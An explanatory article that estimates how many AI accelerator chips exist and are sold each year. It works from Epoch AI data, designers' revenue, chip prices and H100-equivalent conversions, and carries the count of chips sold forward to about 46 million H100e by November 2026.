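# How many AI chips exist, how many are made each year, and how many the announced power targets would need

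## What is being counted: chips, computing power or electric power?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic AI uses, which is huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and then to run them for users, a step called inference. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the growth of AI, and it is the source of much of what is publicly known about chip numbers.

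The figure of 20 million is an estimate, since chip designers rarely publish their sales. A recent chip can do the work of several older ones, so researchers often prefer to add up computing power instead of counting chips. AI companies tend to announce their plans in gigawatts of electricity. Comparing the chips that exist with the chips that companies say they need therefore requires converting between these units, and the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

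### Which processors count

Nvidia, the largest designer, calls its AI chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. Its recent generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, mostly for their own data centres. AMD's Instinct line competes with Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese design.

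Most of these companies design their chips and have TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, make them. TSMC produces nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Huawei is the exception, because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC and pushed it towards a separate manufacturing chain. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom, another chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google.

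Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the figure of 20 million, covers only dedicated accelerators. It excludes gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars and the ordinary processors (CPUs) in phones, laptops and servers. These matter little to the total, although some can run a small AI model. Nvidia's gaming and car chips bring in little of its revenue, close to 90% of which has come from its data-centre division in recent years, and CPUs are far worse at parallel arithmetic.

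The boundary is less clear for accelerators from smaller programmes, such as Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips sold by start-ups like Cerebras. Epoch AI doesn't track these and thinks that together they probably hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That guess is based on limited research into each company, supply-chain evidence, and partly the assumption that a bigger rival would be better known by now. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, enough to be noticeable in a plain count, but most are probably older models, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

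### Dies and packages

The word "chip" can mean a die or a finished package. Factories print circuits on wafers, which are thin silicon discs typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Each piece cut from the wafer is a die. The finished package that goes into a server holds one or more computing dies with stacks of fast memory beside them. Epoch AI's tally of a chip's component costs includes the dies, the memory, the packaging and small parts such as the board. Network switches, host CPUs and cooling count as part of the data centre.

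An H100 package has one computing die, so for years it made no difference whether people counted dies or packages. A Blackwell package has two. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide on which the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. According to the slide's small print, there are two GPUs per chip, so Epoch AI reads the 6 million as 3 million packages. On that reading, Nvidia had shipped 1 million fewer Blackwell packages than Hopper packages, even though the slide's GPU count was 50% higher for Blackwell.

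Nvidia's larger products can also be counted in more than one way. Its GB200 "superchip" joins two Blackwell packages to one CPU. Most customers buy these superchips in a server rack, the NVL72, which holds 72 packages, or 144 GPUs by Huang's count. The same ambiguity applies to Google's seventh-generation TPU (the TPUv7, or Ironwood), which Google (2025) describes as the first TPU with two computing dies. The usual convention, which Epoch AI follows, is to count packages.

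### H100-equivalents

A count of packages still treats a new chip and an old one alike. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that there were 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs (the B200 and B300 as they come in Nvidia's rack systems) at the end of 2025, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power between them. Those 3.4 million chips were about 17% of the 20 million shipped. The other 83% had the remaining 60% of the computing power, so these Blackwell GPUs had, on average, about three times as much computing power per chip as the rest.

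The usual remedy is to convert every chip into Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The resulting unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. For a batch of N identical chips:

$$\text{H100e} = N \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

The TPUv7 can perform 4,614 trillion such operations a second and the H100 about 1,980 trillion, a ratio of about 2.3. One million TPUv7s are therefore equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s (2.3 million H100e).

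An 8-bit format stores each number in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster, and AI developers have found that their models still work well with fairly imprecise numbers. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because the major AI labs now use them widely for both training and inference. The choice usually has little effect on comparisons between chips, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of most of them.

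The ratios vary widely. In the table below, the B200 figure is half the 4-bit speed that *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists, and the TPUv7 figure is Google's. The others follow from the specifications and ratios that Epoch AI uses. Cambricon is a smaller Chinese chip designer.

| Chip | Designer | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip |
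|---|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 512 | 0.26 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about 1,300 | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,500 to 1,600 | about 0.8 |
| H100 | Nvidia | about 1,980 | 1 |
| B200 | Nvidia | about 4,500 | about 2.3 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 4,614 | 2.3 |

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had an estimated 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or about 480,000 H100e. A chip count can also be lower than the H100e figure. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65% more than in the quarter before, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Computing power grew faster because the shipments shifted towards more powerful TPU models.

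Epoch AI itself calls H100e "an imperfect proxy". The formula uses peak speed, which no real workload sustains. Well-tuned jobs commonly reach 35 to 50% of the peak and poorly tuned ones 10 to 20%, depending on the software and on how fast the chips can exchange data. Google Cloud similarly warns customers in *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* that an application may not be able to use a chip's high specifications.

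The formula doesn't include memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 3.35 terabytes a second. Its successor, the H200, has 141 gigabytes and reads at 4.8 terabytes a second, yet each counts as one H100e. The H200 is clearly better for generating text, because a chip doing that has to fetch the model's parameters from memory over and over, and memory speed often limits how fast it can work.

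In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) of Epoch AI proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. In a companion analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e would therefore be a poor guide to how many users the world's chips can serve.

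For some chips the ratio is an estimate. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. H100e remains in use mainly because a peak speed is available, or can at least be guessed, for every chip on the market, and because the chips are built to do arithmetic. It works well enough for a world total but is much less reliable for ranking two chips on a particular job.

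### Stock, flow and chips that are not yet working

The stock, or installed base, is every AI chip that buyers have received so far and can still use. The flow is the number made or delivered in a year. With a slow-growing product such as cars, the stock is many times the flow. AI chips are different: according to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that growth had always been so. If the latest year's flow is F, the year before contributed F/2.5, the year before that F/2.5², and the stock is

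$$F\left(1 + \frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2.5^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{F}{1 - 0.4} \approx 1.67F$$

The latest year alone then supplies 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest two years supply 84%.

This is why estimates of the stock don't need to account for old chips precisely. Epoch AI puts a chip's working life at about three to six years but doesn't subtract retired chips, so its "stock" is really cumulative sales. The resulting error is small in H100e and somewhat larger in a plain count of chips, where older models make up a larger share of the total because the number of chips has grown more slowly than their computing power.

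A chip passes through several stages between the factory and a working data centre, and published numbers refer to different stages. Estimates for the TPU cover chips that Broadcom has produced. Estimates for Nvidia start from revenue, which can be recorded later than the chips ship. For example, Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips by autumn 2026 but had recorded no Rubin sales for the quarter that ended in July. A delivered chip still needs a server, a building and a power supply before it is operational. The delay between sale and first use is called the deployment lag.

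Companies don't always make clear which stage they mean. In February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI leaned towards running because Amazon also said the chips were fully subscribed. Epoch AI allowed for an error of perhaps 10% either way.

The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most developers of the leading models rent their computing power, so a chip that Microsoft owns may be used by another company for its whole life.

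### Watts and gigawatts

Every chip has a thermal design power, or TDP, which is roughly the most electric power it can draw continuously. For current AI chips it is around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Multiplying TDP by the number of chips gives the power demand of the chips alone. But chips also need servers, which contain CPUs, memory and fans, and cables and switches to connect those servers. IT power is the power drawn by all this equipment, including the chips. Facility power is IT power plus the power used for cooling and lost in the electrical system.

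Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the TDP of its AI chips. If a site has 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, the chips account for 100 megawatts and the site needs a supply of about 200. An announced figure of 200 megawatts could therefore mean 100,000 chips if it covers the whole site, or 200,000 if it covers only the chips.

A gigawatt is one billion watts. It is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is used. A group of data centres with one gigawatt of capacity can draw up to that much power at any moment. Running at full load for a year, the group would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy, the unit in which statistics on electricity consumption usually appear. "A gigawatt a year" normally means one gigawatt of new capacity added each year.

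AI companies state their plans in gigawatts because they must arrange land and electricity years ahead, often before the chips that will fill the buildings exist. Gigawatts can also describe any mix of chip designs, and they track spending fairly well because the power used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat.

Some deals are still stated in chips. *AI Chip Architectures* (Peake) lists an agreement that gives Anthropic up to a million TPUs, alongside commitments of 6 gigawatts each from OpenAI and Meta to AMD. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2025) describes Anthropic's TPU purchase in gigawatts, as "1GW+".

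A gigawatt can support more computing as chips improve, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Over the two years, power therefore grew ninefold and computing about sixteenfold, so each gigawatt was doing nearly 1.8 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023.

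## How can chips be counted when their makers do not publish sales?

Chip designers report their revenue to investors even when they don't publish how many chips they sell. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives an estimate of the number sold. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, AMD, Google and, in part, Cambricon, and uses other evidence for Amazon and Huawei. Most of the error comes from not knowing exactly what the revenue includes or what customers paid.

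### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Until 2026 it divided that revenue into "compute" (GPUs and the equipment sold with them) and "networking" (the cables and switches that connect them). Epoch AI bases its chip count on compute revenue, which was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2025 mostly covers calendar 2024.) Some compute revenue comes from software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent.

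The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives reveal a good deal in their quarterly commentary to investors. For example, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, and at nearly 70% of compute revenue for the next quarter. They also disclose sales to China, where Nvidia sold slower versions of its chips to comply with US export rules. One of these, the Hopper-based H20, brought in about 13% of revenue from February 2024 until the US government blocked its export in April 2025. Epoch AI simplifies the breakdown by counting H200s together with H100s and treating sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, as zero.

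Price is the hardest input to pin down. Fortune (2024) put Hopper chips at an estimated $30,000 to $40,000, with some resellers asking several times as much. By September 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Some of the spread reflects real changes over time and between customers, but some of it comes from people pricing different things. One estimate found that an eight-GPU H100 server cost about 38% more than its eight GPUs alone. That extra money adds to Nvidia's revenue when Nvidia sells the whole server, but most of it doesn't when Dell or Supermicro builds the server. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this rather than modeling the server market in detail.

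Blackwell prices are even harder to estimate, because most customers buy the chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price pays for networking, which Nvidia booked separately. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so if Nvidia keeps 75 to 80% of the price as gross margin, the chip sells for $25,000 to $32,000. Huang put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024. Epoch AI's final estimate for the GB200 was $33,000 to $42,000. The GB300 costs more, largely because it has about 100 gigabytes of extra memory, which adds about $6,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin.

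The table below lists Epoch AI's price estimates for the main chips. The TPU prices are what Google pays Broadcom, and the Trainium2 figure is Amazon's unit cost, so neither compares directly with what Nvidia's customers pay.

| Chip | Estimated price per chip |
|---|---|
| A100 (2022–2023) | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 (2023) | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 (2024) | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 |
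| H20 (2024) | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $25,000–30,000 |
| TPUv6e | $3,400–5,000 |
| TPUv7 | $9,800–14,700 |
| Trainium2 | about $4,000 |
| Siyuan 590 (2025) | about $8,500 |

### Fiscal 2025 as a worked example

Epoch AI's model works quarter by quarter, but a single year is enough to show the method. Of the $102.3 billion in compute revenue for fiscal 2025, roughly $100 billion came from hardware. Blackwell had only just gone on sale and accounts for $11 billion. The H20's 13% share is another $13 billion. A100 sales had almost ended by then, so the remaining $76 billion goes to the H100 and H200. For a central price, Epoch AI uses the geometric mean of its range (the square root of the low price times the high price), which is about $28,200 for Hopper in 2024:

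$$\frac{\$76\ \text{billion}}{\$28{,}200} \approx 2.7\ \text{million chips}$$

The same division for the other two products gives the following.

| Product | Revenue | Central price | Chips | Range from prices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $76 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million | 2.4–3.0 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.9–1.3 million |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $37,200 | 0.3 million | 0.26–0.33 million |
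| Total | $100 billion | | 4.1 million | 3.5–4.7 million |

The H20 figure in the table agrees with a separate estimate. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. A plain count of chips can mislead, because the H20 makes up about a quarter of the chips in the table but, at roughly 0.15 H100e each, adds less than 5% of the computing power.

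The range of 3.5 to 4.7 million comes from assuming that all three prices are wrong in the same direction, which is a little too pessimistic. It also ignores any error in the revenue split. A Monte Carlo simulation addresses both problems. A computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, does the division, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results give the 90% interval. Epoch AI runs such simulations for Google, AMD and Huawei, and gives 90% intervals wherever it can.

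### Nvidia's own count

Huang's slide of 28 October 2025, which showed 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwell dies, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. He said on stage that the Blackwell figure counted each two-die package twice, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*, but some news coverage left this out. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025), citing CNBC, reports 6 million Blackwell units shipped, without that explanation.

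Nvidia's revenue was too low for it to have sold 6 million packages. The company took in $111 billion of compute revenue from February to October 2025, plus $11 billion from Blackwell sales in the quarter before. Even if all $122 billion had come from Blackwell, 6 million packages would have sold for an average of about $20,000 each, well below any of the reported prices. For 3 million packages, the average would be at most about $41,000, which is consistent with those prices.

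SemiAnalysis had warned that Nvidia would count dies rather than packages from Rubin onwards and call its next 72-package rack the NVL144. But Nvidia calls the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72 in its November 2026 results, so it seems to have changed its mind.

Against Huang's figures, Epoch AI's model does fairly well:

| Shipped by October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
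|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips. They cancel less well in computing power, because the model undercounts the more powerful chip, Blackwell. If each Blackwell counts as 2.3 H100e, the model's estimate of computing power is about 7% too low.

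I'd put less weight on the Hopper result than on the Blackwell one, because Epoch AI used Huang's statement when setting its Hopper prices.

CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Huang's slide also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, and Huang is very unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million. Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly to fit the disclosure. The extra $26 billion may partly reflect rounding, server parts, and revenue from L40s or other generations.

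The Blackwell shortfall is harder to explain. Rounding can't account for it, since 2.54 million packages would be about 5.1 million dies, and the chief executive of a listed company is more likely to round down than up. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers would cover only about 200,000 Blackwells, less than half of the missing 460,000. Prices could explain the rest, because Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, and the standalone versions are cheaper. An average price about 15% lower would close the whole gap on its own.

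Huang's slide also forecast $500 billion of revenue from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, which is harder to reconcile with a count of dies. If those GPUs are dies as well, the revenue comes to $50,000 per package, above Epoch AI's range for either Blackwell model. Rubin chips probably cost more, though, and the $500 billion may include networking. Epoch AI does not resolve the discrepancy.

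The method has become harder to apply since then. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) replaced its split between compute and networking revenue with one between "Hyperscale" (large cloud and consumer internet companies) and "ACIE" (AI clouds, industry and other enterprises). That release still gave compute revenue under the old system, at $60.4 billion, but the August release from Nvidia (2026) did not. For the quarter that ended in October, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion from Hyperscale and $47.5 billion from ACIE. These categories help show who is buying, but not how many chips they get.

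Analysts can still estimate the compute share from its past trend. The share fell from 89% in fiscal 2025 to 82% in the quarter to January 2026, for which Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives $51.3 billion of compute revenue and $11.0 billion of networking revenue. By April it was 80%. If the share in the latest quarter was between 75% and 82%, compute revenue was $81 billion to $88 billion. This range adds less uncertainty than the prices do. Over time, a dollar of compute revenue may come to represent fewer GPUs, because Nvidia now sells more products besides GPUs, including its Vera CPUs and an inference chip from Groq.

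### Google and AMD

Google keeps most of its TPUs, so they can't be counted from its own sales. But it buys the chips from Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI semiconductors. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70% of that revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Meta, the other large customer that year, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion, a figure that depends more on analysts' views of Google's share.

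Nobody publishes a price for a TPU either, so Epoch AI works out what one costs to make. It adds up the component costs and gets $4,600 to $5,500 for a TPUv7. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at about 60%. For a chip that costs $5,000 to make:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{cost}}{1 - \text{margin}} = \frac{\$5{,}000}{1 - 0.6} = \$12{,}500$$

The estimated price depends heavily on the assumed margin. A 50% margin, the low end of Epoch AI's range, gives a price of $10,000, and a 65% margin gives about $14,300. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000. The news site The Information also reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

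The mix of models matters even more for a plain count of chips. A billion dollars buys about 240,000 TPUv6es or about 83,000 TPUv7s. Google doesn't disclose the mix, so Epoch AI infers it from launch dates and conversations with experts, who describe production lines that switch quickly from one model to the next. Misdating a switch by a few months could therefore change a quarter's count considerably.

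AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server CPUs. The company disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but gave much less detail for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up between 25 and 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025, a 1.6-fold range. Prices are also uncertain, as the MI325X might have sold for $10,000 or $20,000.

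### Amazon: a miss and a correction

Amazon's Trainium chips provide the best example of an estimate going wrong. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two very large campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon later disclosed that the total was 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the true figure, which fell below the range.

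Both steps contributed to the error. Epoch AI now thinks the two campuses had only about 1 million chips running at the end of 2025, because Indiana had about 714,000 instead of the 1 million Amazon had planned. If the total was 1.4 million, the campuses held nearly three-quarters of it, not half. Morgan Stanley had come much closer in early 2025 by looking at the packaging capacity TSMC had set aside for Amazon. It forecast about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, which matches Epoch AI's current estimate.

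Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure for the Trainium2, but the numbers for Amazon's other chips remain unclear. It estimates that 200,000 to 1 million of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were produced in 2024. The research firm Omdia counted 1.3 million Amazon chips of all types that year but did not say how many were new ones. The uncertainty about the older chips matters less for total computing power because each is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. Even a million of them would provide only around 20% of the computing power in Amazon's own chips. As of February 2026, Epoch AI's estimates did not include the newer Trainium3.

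### Huawei and Cambricon

For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other people's estimates, which differ widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, though it may have counted only the chips that China can make without foreign parts. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is the most detailed, and estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

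That choice also affects the error range. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's mix, at the same computing power per chip, would give about 390,000, well below that interval. The interval is therefore narrower than the disagreement among the analysts, and its reliability depends on whether it was right to trust one of them.

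Cambricon, a much smaller company, publishes its unit sales, unlike the others. Its annual report lists 117,436 units sold in 2025. Some of these were small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres, and they brought in 3.39 million yuan. Epoch AI estimates that they sold for about 471 yuan each, which implies about 7,200 of them and leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. The price is rough, but the small chips are only 6% of the total, so an error in it would hardly change the Siyuan 590 count.

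### How far off could the estimates be?

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Nvidia's disclosure fell comfortably within that range, but Amazon's did not. Epoch AI is most confident about its Nvidia estimates and says it is least confident about those for Amazon, though its reasons for ranking Amazon last seem to predate the 1.4 million figure.

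With that figure available, the evidence is weakest for Huawei among the larger designers, because it all comes from outside analysts. Uncertainty about Google's chips probably matters more for a world total. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times Huawei's estimated output for all of 2025. A 30% error in the TPU count would therefore outweigh quite a large error in the count of Huawei's Ascend chips.

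Epoch AI's figures also have gaps. They begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and they leave out several Chinese companies with sizable sales. IDC, a market research firm, counted 265,000 accelerator cards from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is more than twice as many as Cambricon, which Epoch AI does track. Leaving these companies out affects the count of chips more than the total computing power. Chinese vendors other than Huawei and Cambricon shipped about 720,000 cards in all. If each was about as powerful as a Siyuan 590, they would add roughly 190,000 H100e, or less than 2% of the more than 10 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide for the year.

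### Comparison with other counts

For the companies that both organisations cover, IDC's 2025 figures are close to Epoch AI's. IDC counts about 812,000 Huawei cards, against Epoch AI's 800,000, and 116,000 Cambricon cards, against 110,000. The Huawei match is encouraging, but the Cambricon match is weaker evidence because IDC's figure is very close to the total in Cambricon's annual report, and both counts may be based on that report.

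IDC's and Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia chips in China differ widely. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards there in 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of that year before the ban took hold, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's price. IDC probably includes cheaper cards that Epoch AI leaves out, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to add figures from the two sources together.

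The research firm DIGITIMES, in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure of 1.65 million for Chinese vendors. Much of the difference may be because DIGITIMES counts only "high-end" chips. Fuller counts are sold commercially. Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026), for instance, gives subscribers shipments and average prices by vendor.

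### Does the count cover only 10 to 20% of the world's chips?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a list of individual computing clusters and puts its coverage at 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Epoch AI maintains this list, as *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), separately from the data behind its estimate of growth in global AI computing power. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site, mistakenly applied the percentage to the growth estimate, in a headline adding that the figure "Covers Only 10-20% of the Total".

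A list of clusters misses every site that nobody has reported publicly. Sales estimates don't have this problem, because Nvidia's revenue includes chips for secret data centres. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells outside China by October 2025. If Epoch AI's sales data had captured only 10 to 20% of Nvidia's chips, the total would have been between 34 and 68 million.

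## How many AI chips exist today?

By the end of November 2026, chip designers had sold about 46 million H100e of AI chips, in roughly 33 million packages. About 37 million H100e was probably running in data centres. These figures are extrapolations from the end of 2025, when the total sold was about 20 million H100e. The true total sold by the end of November could plausibly be from 38 to 56 million H100e.

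### The stock at the end of 2025

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s (H100e). Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The January figure was lower partly because its data ended before the end of 2025.

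Epoch AI also publishes quarterly estimates. The late January version totals 20.7 million chips (18.1 million H100e) and 11.9 gigawatts of chip power. It counts 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million. Its data for the last quarter of 2025 are also incomplete, because the Nvidia figures end on 26 October, the Google figures end on 2 November, and there are no AMD figures for that quarter.

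Nvidia's revenue can fill the largest gap. The company took in $51.3 billion of compute revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. About 73% of that quarter fell in 2025, so roughly $37 billion covers the missing weeks. At an average of $41,000 per Blackwell, that is 900,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, a little more than a standalone B200, because Blackwells in rack systems have a 10% higher speed rating, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For Google and AMD, the simplest assumption is that sales continued at their third-quarter pace.

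| | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Chip power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the January data | 20.7 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| Trainium2 correction | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Nvidia, 27 October to 31 December | +0.9 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Google, November and December | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| AMD, October to December | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| End of 2025 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 12.8 |

The result agrees with the May estimate of 20 million H100e. Nvidia accounts for 13.6 million of it, which is consistent with the figure of "over 13 million" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

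The number of chips and the number of H100e are so close only by coincidence. Millions of older TPUs, A100s and H20s each have a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and by the end of 2025 the Blackwells, which are more powerful than an H100, had roughly offset that shortfall.

Doubling the chip power to allow for servers, networking and cooling gives about 26 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI also puts the total in the tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

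### Carrying the count forward to late 2026

Designers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of December, so they added about 4 million in the last quarter. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. If that growth continued through 2026, the total sold by the end of November, in millions of H100e, was

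$$20 + 4\left(g + g^2 + g^3\right) + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 4g^4 \approx 46, \qquad g = 2.5^{1/4} \approx 1.26$$

The bracket covers the first three quarters of 2026, and the last term covers October and November, which are two-thirds of the fourth quarter.

The growth rate is the main assumption. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Measured from 2022, the trend is steeper, at 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), because additions grew about sixfold in 2023 alone.

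| Yearly growth of quarterly additions | Sold by end of June 2026 | Sold by end of September 2026 | Sold by end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (a slowdown) | 30 million H100e | 37 million | 42 million |
| 2.5-fold (trend since 2024) | 31 million | 39 million | 46 million |
| 3.3-fold (trend since 2022) | 33 million | 42 million | 51 million |

The starting figure could also be wrong. Nvidia's October 2025 disclosure suggested that Epoch AI had underestimated the computing power of Nvidia's chips by about 7%. Allowing for a 10% error in either direction widens the November range to 38 to 56 million.

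Nvidia's 2026 revenue provides a partial check on the 2.5-fold path. From February to October, its compute revenue was about $217 billion, assuming that the middle quarter, which Nvidia did not break down, was halfway between the quarters before and after it. If every chip were a GB300 at $43,000, that would be about 5 million chips, or 12.8 million H100e. On the 2.5-fold path, the world would add 21 million H100e over the same months, so Nvidia's share of additions would be 61%, compared with about two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025. A modest fall is plausible because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has Broadcom's TPU shipments doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, which would be about a quarter of the world's third-quarter additions.

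Li's finding that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year is also consistent with these estimates. At that rate, the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 would become 31 million by mid-2026, the same as the middle row. The 16 million sold by September 2025 would become 42 million a year later, slightly above the middle row. But Li used the same sales database, so the agreement doesn't show that the data are correct.

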